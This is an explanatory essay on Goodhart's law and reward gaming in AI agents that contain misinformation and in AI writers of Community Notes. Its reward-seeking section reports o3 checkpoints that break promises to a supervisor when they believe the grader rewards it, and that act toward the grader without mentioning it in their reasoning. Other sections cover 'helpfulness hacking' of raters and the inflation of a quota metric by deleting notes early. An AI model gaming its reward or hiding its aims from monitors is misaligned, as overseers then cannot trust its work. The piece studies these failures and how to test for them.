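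A measure tends to become less reliable once people start optimising it. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind the law, and the invented feed can illustrate each one.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the proxy. Calm posts are more likely to be true, but an agent that selects them also selects the false ones among them. Ten of the 40 calm posts are false, so a feed with a perfect proxy score is still a quarter false. The agent has also hidden 20 true posts. The result is worse than the proxy score indicates, but in this example the share of false posts is still lower than before.

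In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range of the proxy fails at extreme values. Suppose the agent shows only the eight calmest posts, and five of them are fake press releases in flat official language. Then 63 per cent of the feed is false, although only 25 per cent of calm posts in general are. The small rise that Pagan and colleagues found at high penalties may be a mild case of this effect.

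The causal form arises because a loud tone and falsehood occur together, but neither causes the other. Loudness therefore helps the platform find false posts, but reducing it doesn't correct them. If the platform stops hiding posts and instead uses a language model to reword every loud one calmly, the proxy again falls to zero, but all 50 false posts are still false and visible.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with aims of their own. The 30 rewritten posts are an example, since their authors want readers and have learned which posts the agent hides. The damage comes later, without any change in the agent's policy. A test in the first week would show that the false share had halved, but the same test a few months later would show it higher than ever, and no one could have predicted the rise from the agent's training data.

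### Nine proxies and larger networks

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on proxy gaming, which were not about the spread of information. They trained agents on nine misspecified rewards in four simulators, then scored them on the true reward. For each misspecified reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

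| Simulator | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the traffic test that rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes, small networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Large networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the slip road never arrived. There was no gradual decline between the two strategies to serve as a warning, so a designer who tested small networks and then deployed a large one would have seen good results until deployment.

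The type of error seemed to matter. The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy gave the right quantities the wrong weights, in three of the four where it measured the wrong concept, and in the only case where it had the wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier blocking example, in which the penalty for a wrongful block could be wrong by a large factor without changing the agent's choice. The four other cases included one of the two Atari rewards, for which size made no difference but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

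Pan and colleagues also measured how closely each proxy tracked the true reward. The correlation was usually positive, and often strong, even where the agent later gamed the proxy. It was lower after training than in the early stages. A past correlation with good outcomes therefore doesn't show that a reward is safe to optimise, just as the moderators couldn't learn from their records what harm blocking everyone would do.

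These results come from networks that are small by today's standards, so they are useful now for the mechanism they show, not for the exact counts. It is still unknown whether containment agents would show the same sudden drops.

### From epidemics to rumours

The pandemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, is the closest to containment. Each day the agent receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or maintains social distancing, which has five stages. The true reward covers public health, the economy and political cost. In one of the two tests, the proxy left out political cost.

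Larger networks learned to impose restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low, so they did better than smaller networks on health and the economy. They scored lower on the true reward because they imposed strict rules before hospitals were busy, which Pan and colleagues expect would anger the public. The judgement that the agent did worse therefore depends on how much weight the designers gave to that anger. Someone who thinks governments should accept public anger in order to save lives could call the same policy a success.

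Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator and omitted the same term from the proxy. Their base policy had a true reward of −12.26, where higher is better. Omitting the term led an agent that optimised the proxy to score far lower, at −29.57, whereas an agent trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65. These are medians over five training runs, and the runs on the proxy varied a good deal.

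Agents that contain information can easily have the same kind of omission, because the fault lies in the reward and has little to do with the virus. Most containment rewards include no penalty for intervening. The planner in *Breaking the Spatio-Temporal Mismatch* learned to isolate automated accounts before a breaking news event began, much as the pandemic agent learned to act before hospitals filled up. If such a planner made mistakes, users would see accounts disappear when no rumour was circulating, and its reward has no term for their reaction.

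Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The pandemic simulator has no equivalent of the people who rewrote their posts, because a virus can't study a health department's measurements and adapt to them. A laboratory test can establish whether someone is infected, but the number of misinformed accounts depends on what researchers count as misinformed. People also disagree about how bad it is to hold a given belief, whereas almost everyone agrees that an infection is bad. These differences mostly add ways for a containment reward to go wrong. They also mean that a designer can't use the pandemic figures to estimate how often a containment reward will fail or how large the loss will be.

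### Language models that aim at the grader

Unlike the planners and controllers described so far, which have no representation of a reward, language models can represent the grader (the automated process that scores their outputs) and act on their predictions of what it will score highly. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points was hacking without reward-seeking, since it had no concept of a reward. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but refrains because the grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking. It behaves as the designers wanted, but could start cheating as soon as it concluded that nobody would notice.

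This makes reward-seeking hard to detect. A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do the task as intended will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
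2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents had these preferences the other way round.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. A large difference in favour of whatever the grader supposedly rewards indicates reward-seeking.

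A capable model might disbelieve a claim stated in its prompt, or recognise that it is being tested. Training the model to believe the claim avoids this problem.

The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. At an early stage, the model broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At a late stage, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, widening the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, unless it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

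The gap is more informative than either figure alone. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model more honest, probably because both discussed honesty at length. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations with more neutral preferences, such as which style of quotation mark to use. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the training hadn't just made them more obedient to everyone.

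Rewarding a model for cheating on tests had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, with one trained this way. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some of this. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model took such an action without discussing the grader.

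Højmark and colleagues expect more training to make reward-seeking more common, because working out what the grader will reward helps in almost any task. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind gets reinforced in about one episode in a hundred, while guessing what the grader will reward can be reinforced in every episode. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model and hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

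Arguments like this have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to quantify them. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test explanations of why misaligned traits spread and change the training that causes them.

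In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this type of training. The effect did not replicate. This was one person's single attempt, made during a course, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

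Reward-seeking is not yet a concern for most containment agents, because a network that picks accounts to inform has no beliefs about its grader, but it matters for language models that write corrections. Suppose designers want accurate corrections and train a model on the approval of human raters. A model that has only picked up habits the raters like may keep those habits with a different audience. A reward-seeking model could change what it writes whenever its beliefs about the raters changed. If it came to believe that they preferred confident corrections to accurate ones, it might write confident ones instead. Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks and promises, not corrections, so the size of this effect in models that write corrections is unknown.

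## AI writers of Community Notes, rewarded for approval

X has let language models propose Community Notes since September 2025. People still rate every note, and their ratings determine which notes the public sees and how many notes an AI writer may submit. The true objective is to mislead fewer people, but the proxy reward is raters' approval. An AI writer could earn that approval with accurate notes or with notes that only look accurate to raters.

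### How a note earns helpful status

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply averaged these numbers, a large group with one political outlook could publish any note it liked. Instead, X fits a model that predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the terms:

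- The overall mean, $\mu$, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept, $i_u$, is higher for someone who is generous to notes of every kind.
- The product $f_u f_n$ combines two viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. It is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions.
- The note intercept, $i_n$, is the approval that the other terms can't explain. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

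X infers the viewpoint factors from who has agreed with whom in the past. In practice, these factors correspond closely to left- and right-wing politics, as Li and Bakker note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

Suppose 100 raters rate two notes. Of these raters, 80 lean left and have a factor of −1, and 20 lean right and have a factor of 1. The overall mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.3 for everyone.

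| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bridging note | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average rating is the same for both notes. For the partisan note, the model can reproduce every rating with a factor of −0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. For the bridging note, ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so all the approval above the baseline goes into the intercept. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main thresholds for helpful status as an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, which only the bridging note meets.

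These figures leave out a penalty that X applies when fitting the model, which pulls a note's intercept towards zero when it has few ratings. By Laprevotte's calculation, a note with $k$ ratings keeps $k/(k + 8.97)$ of its intercept. The bridging note would score 0.26 with 10 ratings in the same proportions, and would need 36 to reach 0.40. The penalty stops a handful of friends from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. Since late 2025 X has run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Even so, only 9 per cent of notes are published, on average 26 hours after the post.

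No term in the model records whether a note is true. Accuracy raises the score only if raters notice it and reward it.

### Training a writer on the score

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using the note intercept to train language models. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback:

1. Train a reward model to predict how various types of rater would rate a draft note.
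2. Combine the predicted ratings into a predicted note intercept.
3. Use that intercept as the reward when fine-tuning the model that writes the notes.

This is better than training on average approval, because a model can't earn a high intercept by pleasing only one political side. But the reward is now a prediction of ratings, and ratings are only a rough guide to accuracy.

Li and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained to maximise helpfulness scores could become very good at writing notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are inaccurate. They call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect the risk to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

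A post might, for example, blame a dam failure on sabotage. One draft note says, correctly, that inspectors haven't found the cause. Another blames heavy rain and links to a weather report that never mentions the dam. If raters on both sides find the second draft more satisfying, its predicted intercept is higher, and training makes the model more likely to write notes like it.

Li and colleagues also expect a model trained only on the predicted score to settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or research, which might reduce the blandness but would not improve accuracy.

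Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* and found similar worries. Many already used AI in their work and thought it could help write more notes faster, but they had also seen it produce invented sources and fluent, misleading text.

### X's Community Writer

The team that runs Community Notes also operates the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. Outside developers run others. According to Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team, the Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and is subject to the same quotas. It works in four stages:

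1. **Choosing posts.** X supplies four feeds of posts that users seem to want checked. Users can request a note directly, or ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true. A model trained on past outcomes predicts which posts will get a helpful note, and the writer drops most of the others.
2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and write up to three drafts each. One version has had extra training on what people previously found helpful. Another model then picks the best draft from each.
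3. **Rejecting.** One filter predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. A second compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third looks at screenshots of the post and the cited sources, for example to check that a photo described as old really appears in the older source.
4. **Deleting.** Once a note is submitted, a further model checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems unlikely to reach helpful status. Three ratings are enough if the model is very confident. Otherwise it waits for five.

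Some steps help keep the notes accurate. The drafting models can decline to write a note if a post isn't misleading or the sources are too weak, and the screenshot check can catch a false claim about a photo. But the models that choose posts, predict helpfulness and delete notes all learned from ratings, and the system's stated aim is to maximise the number of helpful notes shown on X. Miller and colleagues describe Grok's extra training in general terms, so it isn't clear whether that training uses the note intercept as a reward.

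Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that reached helpful status, while using 22 per cent of all ratings. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as other notes to reach that status, and they used about a quarter as many ratings for each one that did.

Humans proposed no note for 42 per cent of the posts with a helpful note. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but some of these posts may not have interested any human writer. Either way, raters had no human-written note to compare with the AI's, which would make a persuasive error harder to spot.

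### The posts it skips

The largest feed held about 683,000 posts in those four weeks, and the model that chooses posts let through 17 per cent of them. To see what it missed, Miller and colleagues looked at posts on which a human-written note had reached helpful status. The feed contained 73.4 per cent of these posts before filtering and 55.8 per cent afterwards, so the model discarded about a quarter of the ones in the feed.

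A discarded post can be reconsidered if more users ask for a note, which moves it to a smaller feed with a more lenient filter. On the next-largest feed, coverage after filtering is 64.9 per cent, but the typical post is almost nine hours old when it enters that feed, compared with three hours for the largest one. Some selection is unavoidable because volunteers couldn't rate notes on 683,000 posts, and it is reasonable to lose a quarter of the correctable posts while discarding 83 per cent of the feed.

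These percentages leave out posts on which raters never agree, because the benchmark includes only posts with a helpful note. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a case. After the Los Angeles primary in June 2026, posts claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had updated some of the other candidates' totals a minute before Pratt's, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. The county's records and a review by the Trump administration's own prosecutor in Los Angeles both showed that the claim was false.

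DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, and AI bots wrote 13 of the notes. None of the notes reached helpful status. They had enough ratings, but raters from the two sides could not agree.

A model that learns from such outcomes will predict that the next disputed claim about an election won't get a helpful note, and will skip it. Skipping it makes sense if the goal is to publish as many notes as possible, but less so if the goal is to reduce harm, since false claims that one side is determined to believe may be among the most damaging. The incentive makes this effect likely, but no one has measured it, and the bots that wrote about the Los Angeles count had evidently not learned to avoid the subject.

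### The hit rate and deletion

X decides how many notes an AI writer may submit each day mainly from its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{unhelpful}}{\text{helpful} + \text{unhelpful} + \text{undecided}}.$$

"Unhelpful" covers notes that raters have agreed are not helpful, and "undecided" covers those that still need more ratings. The quota rises steeply with the hit rate:

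| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Suppose an AI writer submits 100 notes, of which 15 end up helpful, 10 unhelpful and 75 undecided. Its hit rate is (15 − 10)/100, or 5 per cent, which allows 15 notes a day. Now suppose it deletes eight of the unhelpful notes before raters reach a verdict. Only two unhelpful verdicts remain, so the hit rate is (15 − 2)/100, or 13 per cent, and the quota is 140. The writer may now submit over nine times as many notes, although the public has seen exactly the same 15. (X also limits how fast a quota can grow, so the full increase might take a while.)

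Deleted notes still count towards the total submitted, so the denominator stays at 100. But X uses the higher of two hit rates, one over the last 100 notes and one over the last 14 days, and the 14-day rate leaves out notes with fewer than 10 ratings and no verdict. If the notes left out include those deleted after a few ratings, the example becomes 13/92, or 14.1 per cent, and the quota rises to 173.

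Deleting a note also helps a writer avoid a separate penalty, because a deleted note never receives a verdict. X cuts a writer's quota to five notes a day if at least three of the last five verdicts on its notes are unhelpful.

Miller and colleagues justify deletion as a way to save raters' time. This matters because 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer than 10 ratings, roughly the minimum for helpful status, and time spent on a hopeless note could go to a better one. When comparing writers, Miller and colleagues count a deleted note as a low-quality outcome, just like an unhelpful verdict, but deletion counts less heavily in the quota formula.

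Early deletion isn't proxy gaming as defined earlier, because removing poor notes probably does some good. But it can greatly raise the hit rate without improving the writing. It could also do harm if early ratings are misleading. An accurate note about a disputed election might attract hostile raters first and be deleted before anyone else sees it. The deletion model reduces this risk by counting ratings separately for each range of viewpoints, but three to five ratings are very few to judge by.

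The formula also penalises writers for taking on disputed claims. If the writer with a hit rate of 13 per cent added 13 accurate notes that raters never agreed on, its hit rate would fall to 13/113, or 11.5 per cent, and its quota would fall from 140 to 95.

Submission quotas favour AI writers whose notes raters approve, even if nobody trains a model on ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 20 per cent is allowed to submit 33 times as many notes as one with a hit rate of 5 per cent, regardless of which is more accurate. Over time, more of the notes on X will come from the writers that raters like best.

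### What raters think of AI notes

Li and Bakker ran the first field test of an AI writer on X. From November 2025 to January 2026, their system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71 per cent of the time, preferred the AI note 16 per cent of the time and preferred the human note 13 per cent.

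Only 13 per cent of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18 per cent of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. AI writers could respond to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The fitting penalty lowers a note's score more when it has fewer ratings. A note that would score 0.50 with unlimited ratings scores 0.43 with 51 ratings, which passes the threshold of 0.40, but only 0.36 with 22. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18.

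*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell 2026), a larger study from the R Street Institute think tank, seems to show a much bigger advantage for AI notes. Purnell analysed seven months of public data up to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts had written 31,464 notes, of which 18.0 per cent reached helpful status, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict either way, raters found 88.8 per cent of AI notes and 68.5 per cent of human notes helpful.

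These figures are less impressive than they look, because the two groups wrote about different posts. AI writers chose from posts that users had already flagged, whereas human contributors can write about any post, and 18 per cent of their notes said the post was not misleading. When Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, the human notes had the higher raw success rate.

Deleting unhelpful notes also raises the success rate among verdicts. In the invented example, deleting eight raises it from 15 in 25 (60 per cent) to 15 in 17 (88 per cent). If AI writers were already deleting weak notes during those seven months, deletion could account for part of the gap between 68.5 and 88.8 per cent.

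In both studies, raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative or biased, than they were with human notes. But they were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary. Purnell describes one note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was only a joke. When raters in his data marked a note unhelpful, they gave "not needed" as a reason 51 per cent of the time for AI notes and 42 per cent of the time for human notes.

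Raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones. About 10 per cent of all ratings of AI notes included that complaint, compared with 11 per cent for human notes (calculated by combining Purnell's figures). So the advantage of AI notes seems to come mainly from tone and sourcing. That would be good news if AI notes are as accurate as human ones, but we would expect the same pattern if raters had missed some well-written errors.

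### Notes reduce reposts if they arrive in time

Helpful notes reduce the spread of the posts they correct. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,753 received a helpful note. To estimate how each noted post would have spread without its note, they used a weighted combination of several posts whose proposed notes had never appeared. They chose the weights so that the combination matched the noted post's history until the note was attached, and they estimated the note's effect from the difference between the two after that point.

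Once a note appeared, a post received 45.7 per cent fewer reposts and 14.0 per cent fewer views than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.4 and 5.7 per cent, because the notes came late. The two repost figures imply that three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. If notes arrived after half the reposts and were just as effective from then on, the lifetime reduction would double to about 23 per cent.

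All of those notes predate the AI writers, whose main expected advantage is speed. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time, not counting the notes it deleted. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note on a health post and another 7.2 hours before a verdict. Even a note written instantly would have to wait for raters, and in Purnell's data AI notes waited about as long for a verdict as human ones, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours.

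The effect on reposts is good evidence that notes change behaviour, but it is little evidence about whether approval is a safe reward. A convincing but false note on an accurate post would probably reduce its reposts too. Errors in published notes matter more as notes gain influence.

### A false draft that spread anyway

A note can also do damage without being published. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of large crowds at a protest in Boston. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note claiming that the video was from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC both confirmed that it was from the October 2025 protest.

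The note never reached helpful status, so only certain X users could see it. But screenshots spread, Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it, and people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI writer later corrected itself.

This was an ordinary mistake rather than proxy gaming, because the note didn't win the approval that would have rewarded its writer. The rating system worked here, and CJR found other inaccurate AI drafts that raters had stopped, including one that seemed not to account for Donald Trump's return to the presidency.

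The reward still had the wrong scope, because the hit-rate formula counts an undecided note the same whether it is a true note that raters ignored or a false one that a senator shared. Deleting the draft wouldn't have removed the screenshots of it. AI writers may submit up to 500 notes a day, so even a low error rate produces many false drafts that someone could screenshot and share.

### Approval and accuracy

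Neither Li and Bakker nor Purnell systematically checked AI notes against the facts. Wu and colleagues came closer to such a check, but with human-written health notes. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, judge whether each note's sources were relevant and whether the note represented them faithfully. Of 634 notes that had reached helpful status, 75 per cent passed both tests, compared with 44 per cent of 634 notes that raters had found unhelpful.

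Raters' approval is therefore informative but unreliable. In this sample of notes by human writers, the correlation between helpful status and passing the tests is about 0.3. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, that correlation may no longer hold once an agent optimises for approval.

One of the failed notes responded to a false claim that 90 per cent of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition. Its only source was a general page about heart disease that didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines, but raters had found it helpful. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. Their results show that raters missed such faults, but not that fluency was the reason, since raters may not have opened the links.

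Miller and colleagues cite a much more favourable result from a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, who found that 97 per cent of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The results may differ because a note can be true even when its source doesn't support it. Allen's study also covers the period before AI writers. It suggests that raters did well when humans wrote all the notes, but it can't show how well they would judge notes by a model trained to win their approval.

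More recent evidence also suggests that notes tend to appear on inaccurate posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. A published note appeared on 7.0 per cent of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6 per cent of those it judged accurate. However, Grok also powers the largest AI writer. If it wrongly judged a post to be false, it could write a mistaken note and also count that note as justified.

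X has also tried giving raters more influence over what the notes say. In its Collaborative Notes, Grok writes a draft and revises it in response to their suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes and found that Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. Human feedback raised the notes' helpfulness scores, but the score was again the note intercept, so the notes may have become more accurate, more persuasive or both. The collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

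### Conditions for gaming, but no demonstration

Nobody has shown that an AI writer on X has learned to win more approval by being less accurate. Showing this would require evidence that a writer's notes became more popular and less accurate as its developers optimised it, or that raters preferred its false notes to its true ones. The field test can't reveal either pattern. Li and Bakker's writer used general-purpose models that weren't specially trained on ratings, although a filter trained on past ratings screened its drafts. Their results show that raters like such a writer's notes, but not what would happen if the writer were trained to please them.

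The conditions for gaming exist. Approval tracks accuracy only loosely, quotas reward approval steeply, and the Community Writer already uses models trained on past ratings at almost every stage. A few operators also have a lot of influence. According to Indicator, eight bots were writing half of all visible notes by May 2026. Purnell warns that a small number of high-volume writers could game the system or introduce a consistent bias. Requiring agreement across viewpoints offers some protection against a political slant, but much less against an error that raters on both sides find plausible.

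Ratings alone can't show whether an AI writer's notes are accurate, because a writer that had learned to pass off false claims as true would also be rated highly. People who can check the evidence would need to audit a sample of the notes that raters approved.

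## Testing whether an agent reduces harm or only the metric

An agent can score well on its reward by gaming it, so a useful test must use information that training didn't use. Tests in a simulator take the fewest resources, but tests with real people are the most informative.

### Outcomes the agent never trained on

A tester can record a second outcome that is not used to train the agent. For example, a simulator that rewards a low infection rate can also count wrongly blocked accounts. The tester makes the agent more capable in steps and compares the two measures at each step, because a weak agent may do well on both while a stronger version does well only on the reward.

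In the earlier network of 1,000 accounts, increasing the agent's action budget could move it from blocking nobody to targeted blocking, then broad blocking, then blocking everyone else. The number of misinformed accounts falls at every step. But if a wrongful block is as bad as a misinformed account, the true penalty falls only at the first step and then rises. A tester who stopped at the budget for targeted blocking would have seen both measures improve.

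Besides network size and training time, Pan and colleagues varied how precisely an agent could act and how well it could observe. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. Checking for a suspiciously high proxy reward therefore does not reliably detect a fall in the true reward.

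Some of the drops that Pan and colleagues found were sudden, so a sweep can't rule out a drop beyond the range it covers. The second outcome also becomes a less reliable check as designers use it to choose between agents. If they train 50 versions and keep the one that does best on the second outcome, they have begun to optimise that outcome as well.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

Even when nobody can measure the true outcome, a tester can check whether an agent behaves differently from a policy that people have already approved. Pan and colleagues turned this into an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly:

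1. They collected 74 policies, trained with networks of different sizes on five of their misspecified rewards.
2. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. The collection leaves out ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier.
3. For each reward, they chose a small or medium-sized network as the trusted policy. Its true reward was acceptable but not the highest possible.
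4. A detector, which never receives the true reward, runs an unknown policy. At regular intervals it compares the policy's action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation.

One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left(\sqrt{p_a} - \sqrt{q_a}\right)^2,$$

where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities that the two policies give to action $a$. Suppose the trusted policy informs account C with probability 0.9 and account B with probability 0.1, while the unknown policy does the reverse. The distance is 0.4. It would be 0 if the policies agreed and 1 if they never chose the same action.

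The detector then reduces all the distances from a run to one score, such as their average or their range. The table shows how often the detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would do this 50 per cent of the time.

| Simulator and error in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Using the average | Using the range |
|---|---|---|---|
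| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong concept | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong concept | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither score works everywhere, perhaps because they pick up different kinds of deviation. A policy that matches the trusted one at 95 steps and differs by 0.4 at the other five has an average distance of only 0.02 but a range of 0.4. One that differs by 0.4 at every step has an average of 0.4 and a range of zero. A tester wouldn't know beforehand which kind to expect. The samples are also small. The 88.1 per cent for the pandemic is 37 of 42 pairs ordered correctly by the detector.

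A large distance from the trusted policy doesn't necessarily mean harm, either. An agent that had found a better way to contain rumours would also set off the alarm, and one that copied the trusted policy's mistakes would not. An alarm is a reason for someone to check what the agent is doing.

### Spread as a surrogate outcome

Medical trials that wait for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate outcome such as tumour growth. In containment, the infection rate is a similar surrogate, since it is available long before anyone knows what people did with the information.

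Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for a surrogate. Once we know a person's surrogate outcome, learning which treatment the person received should tell us nothing more about the true outcome. With $T$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the true outcome, this is

$$Y \perp T \mid S.$$

Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that researchers can test whether a surrogate captures the whole effect of a treatment by fitting a statistical model that predicts the true outcome from both. If it does, the treatment does not improve the prediction once the surrogate is included.

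In a hypothetical example, an agent removes posts containing a false claim about a vaccine and leaves a removal notice in their place. The notices make some people suspect a cover-up. Each row of the table describes 1,000 users.

| | See the claim | Of these, refuse the vaccine | Don't see it | Of these, refuse the vaccine | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 400 | 40 (10%) | 600 | 12 (2%) | 52 |
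| Agent removes posts | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 24 (3%) | 64 |

The agent halves the number of people who see the claim, and in both rows people who see it are more likely to refuse the vaccine. Yet total refusals rise from 52 to 64. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, but the outcome gets worse. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a real case in which a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms won approval. Doctors knew that people with these rhythms were more likely to die of heart problems, but later trials linked the drug to more cardiac deaths.

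Prentice's criterion would detect the problem in the vaccine case, because people with the same exposure refuse more often when the agent is active. But applying the test requires measuring refusals at least once, and harm can rise even when the criterion holds. Suppose 1,000 users each see a claim four times, which harms 1 per cent of them. An agent then removes the claim from half the users' feeds, but the other half now see it six times, which harms 10 per cent of that half. Average exposure falls from four to three, while the number of people harmed rises from 10 to 50. The criterion holds because harm depends only on how often each person saw the claim, and the error comes from using average exposure to judge the agent.

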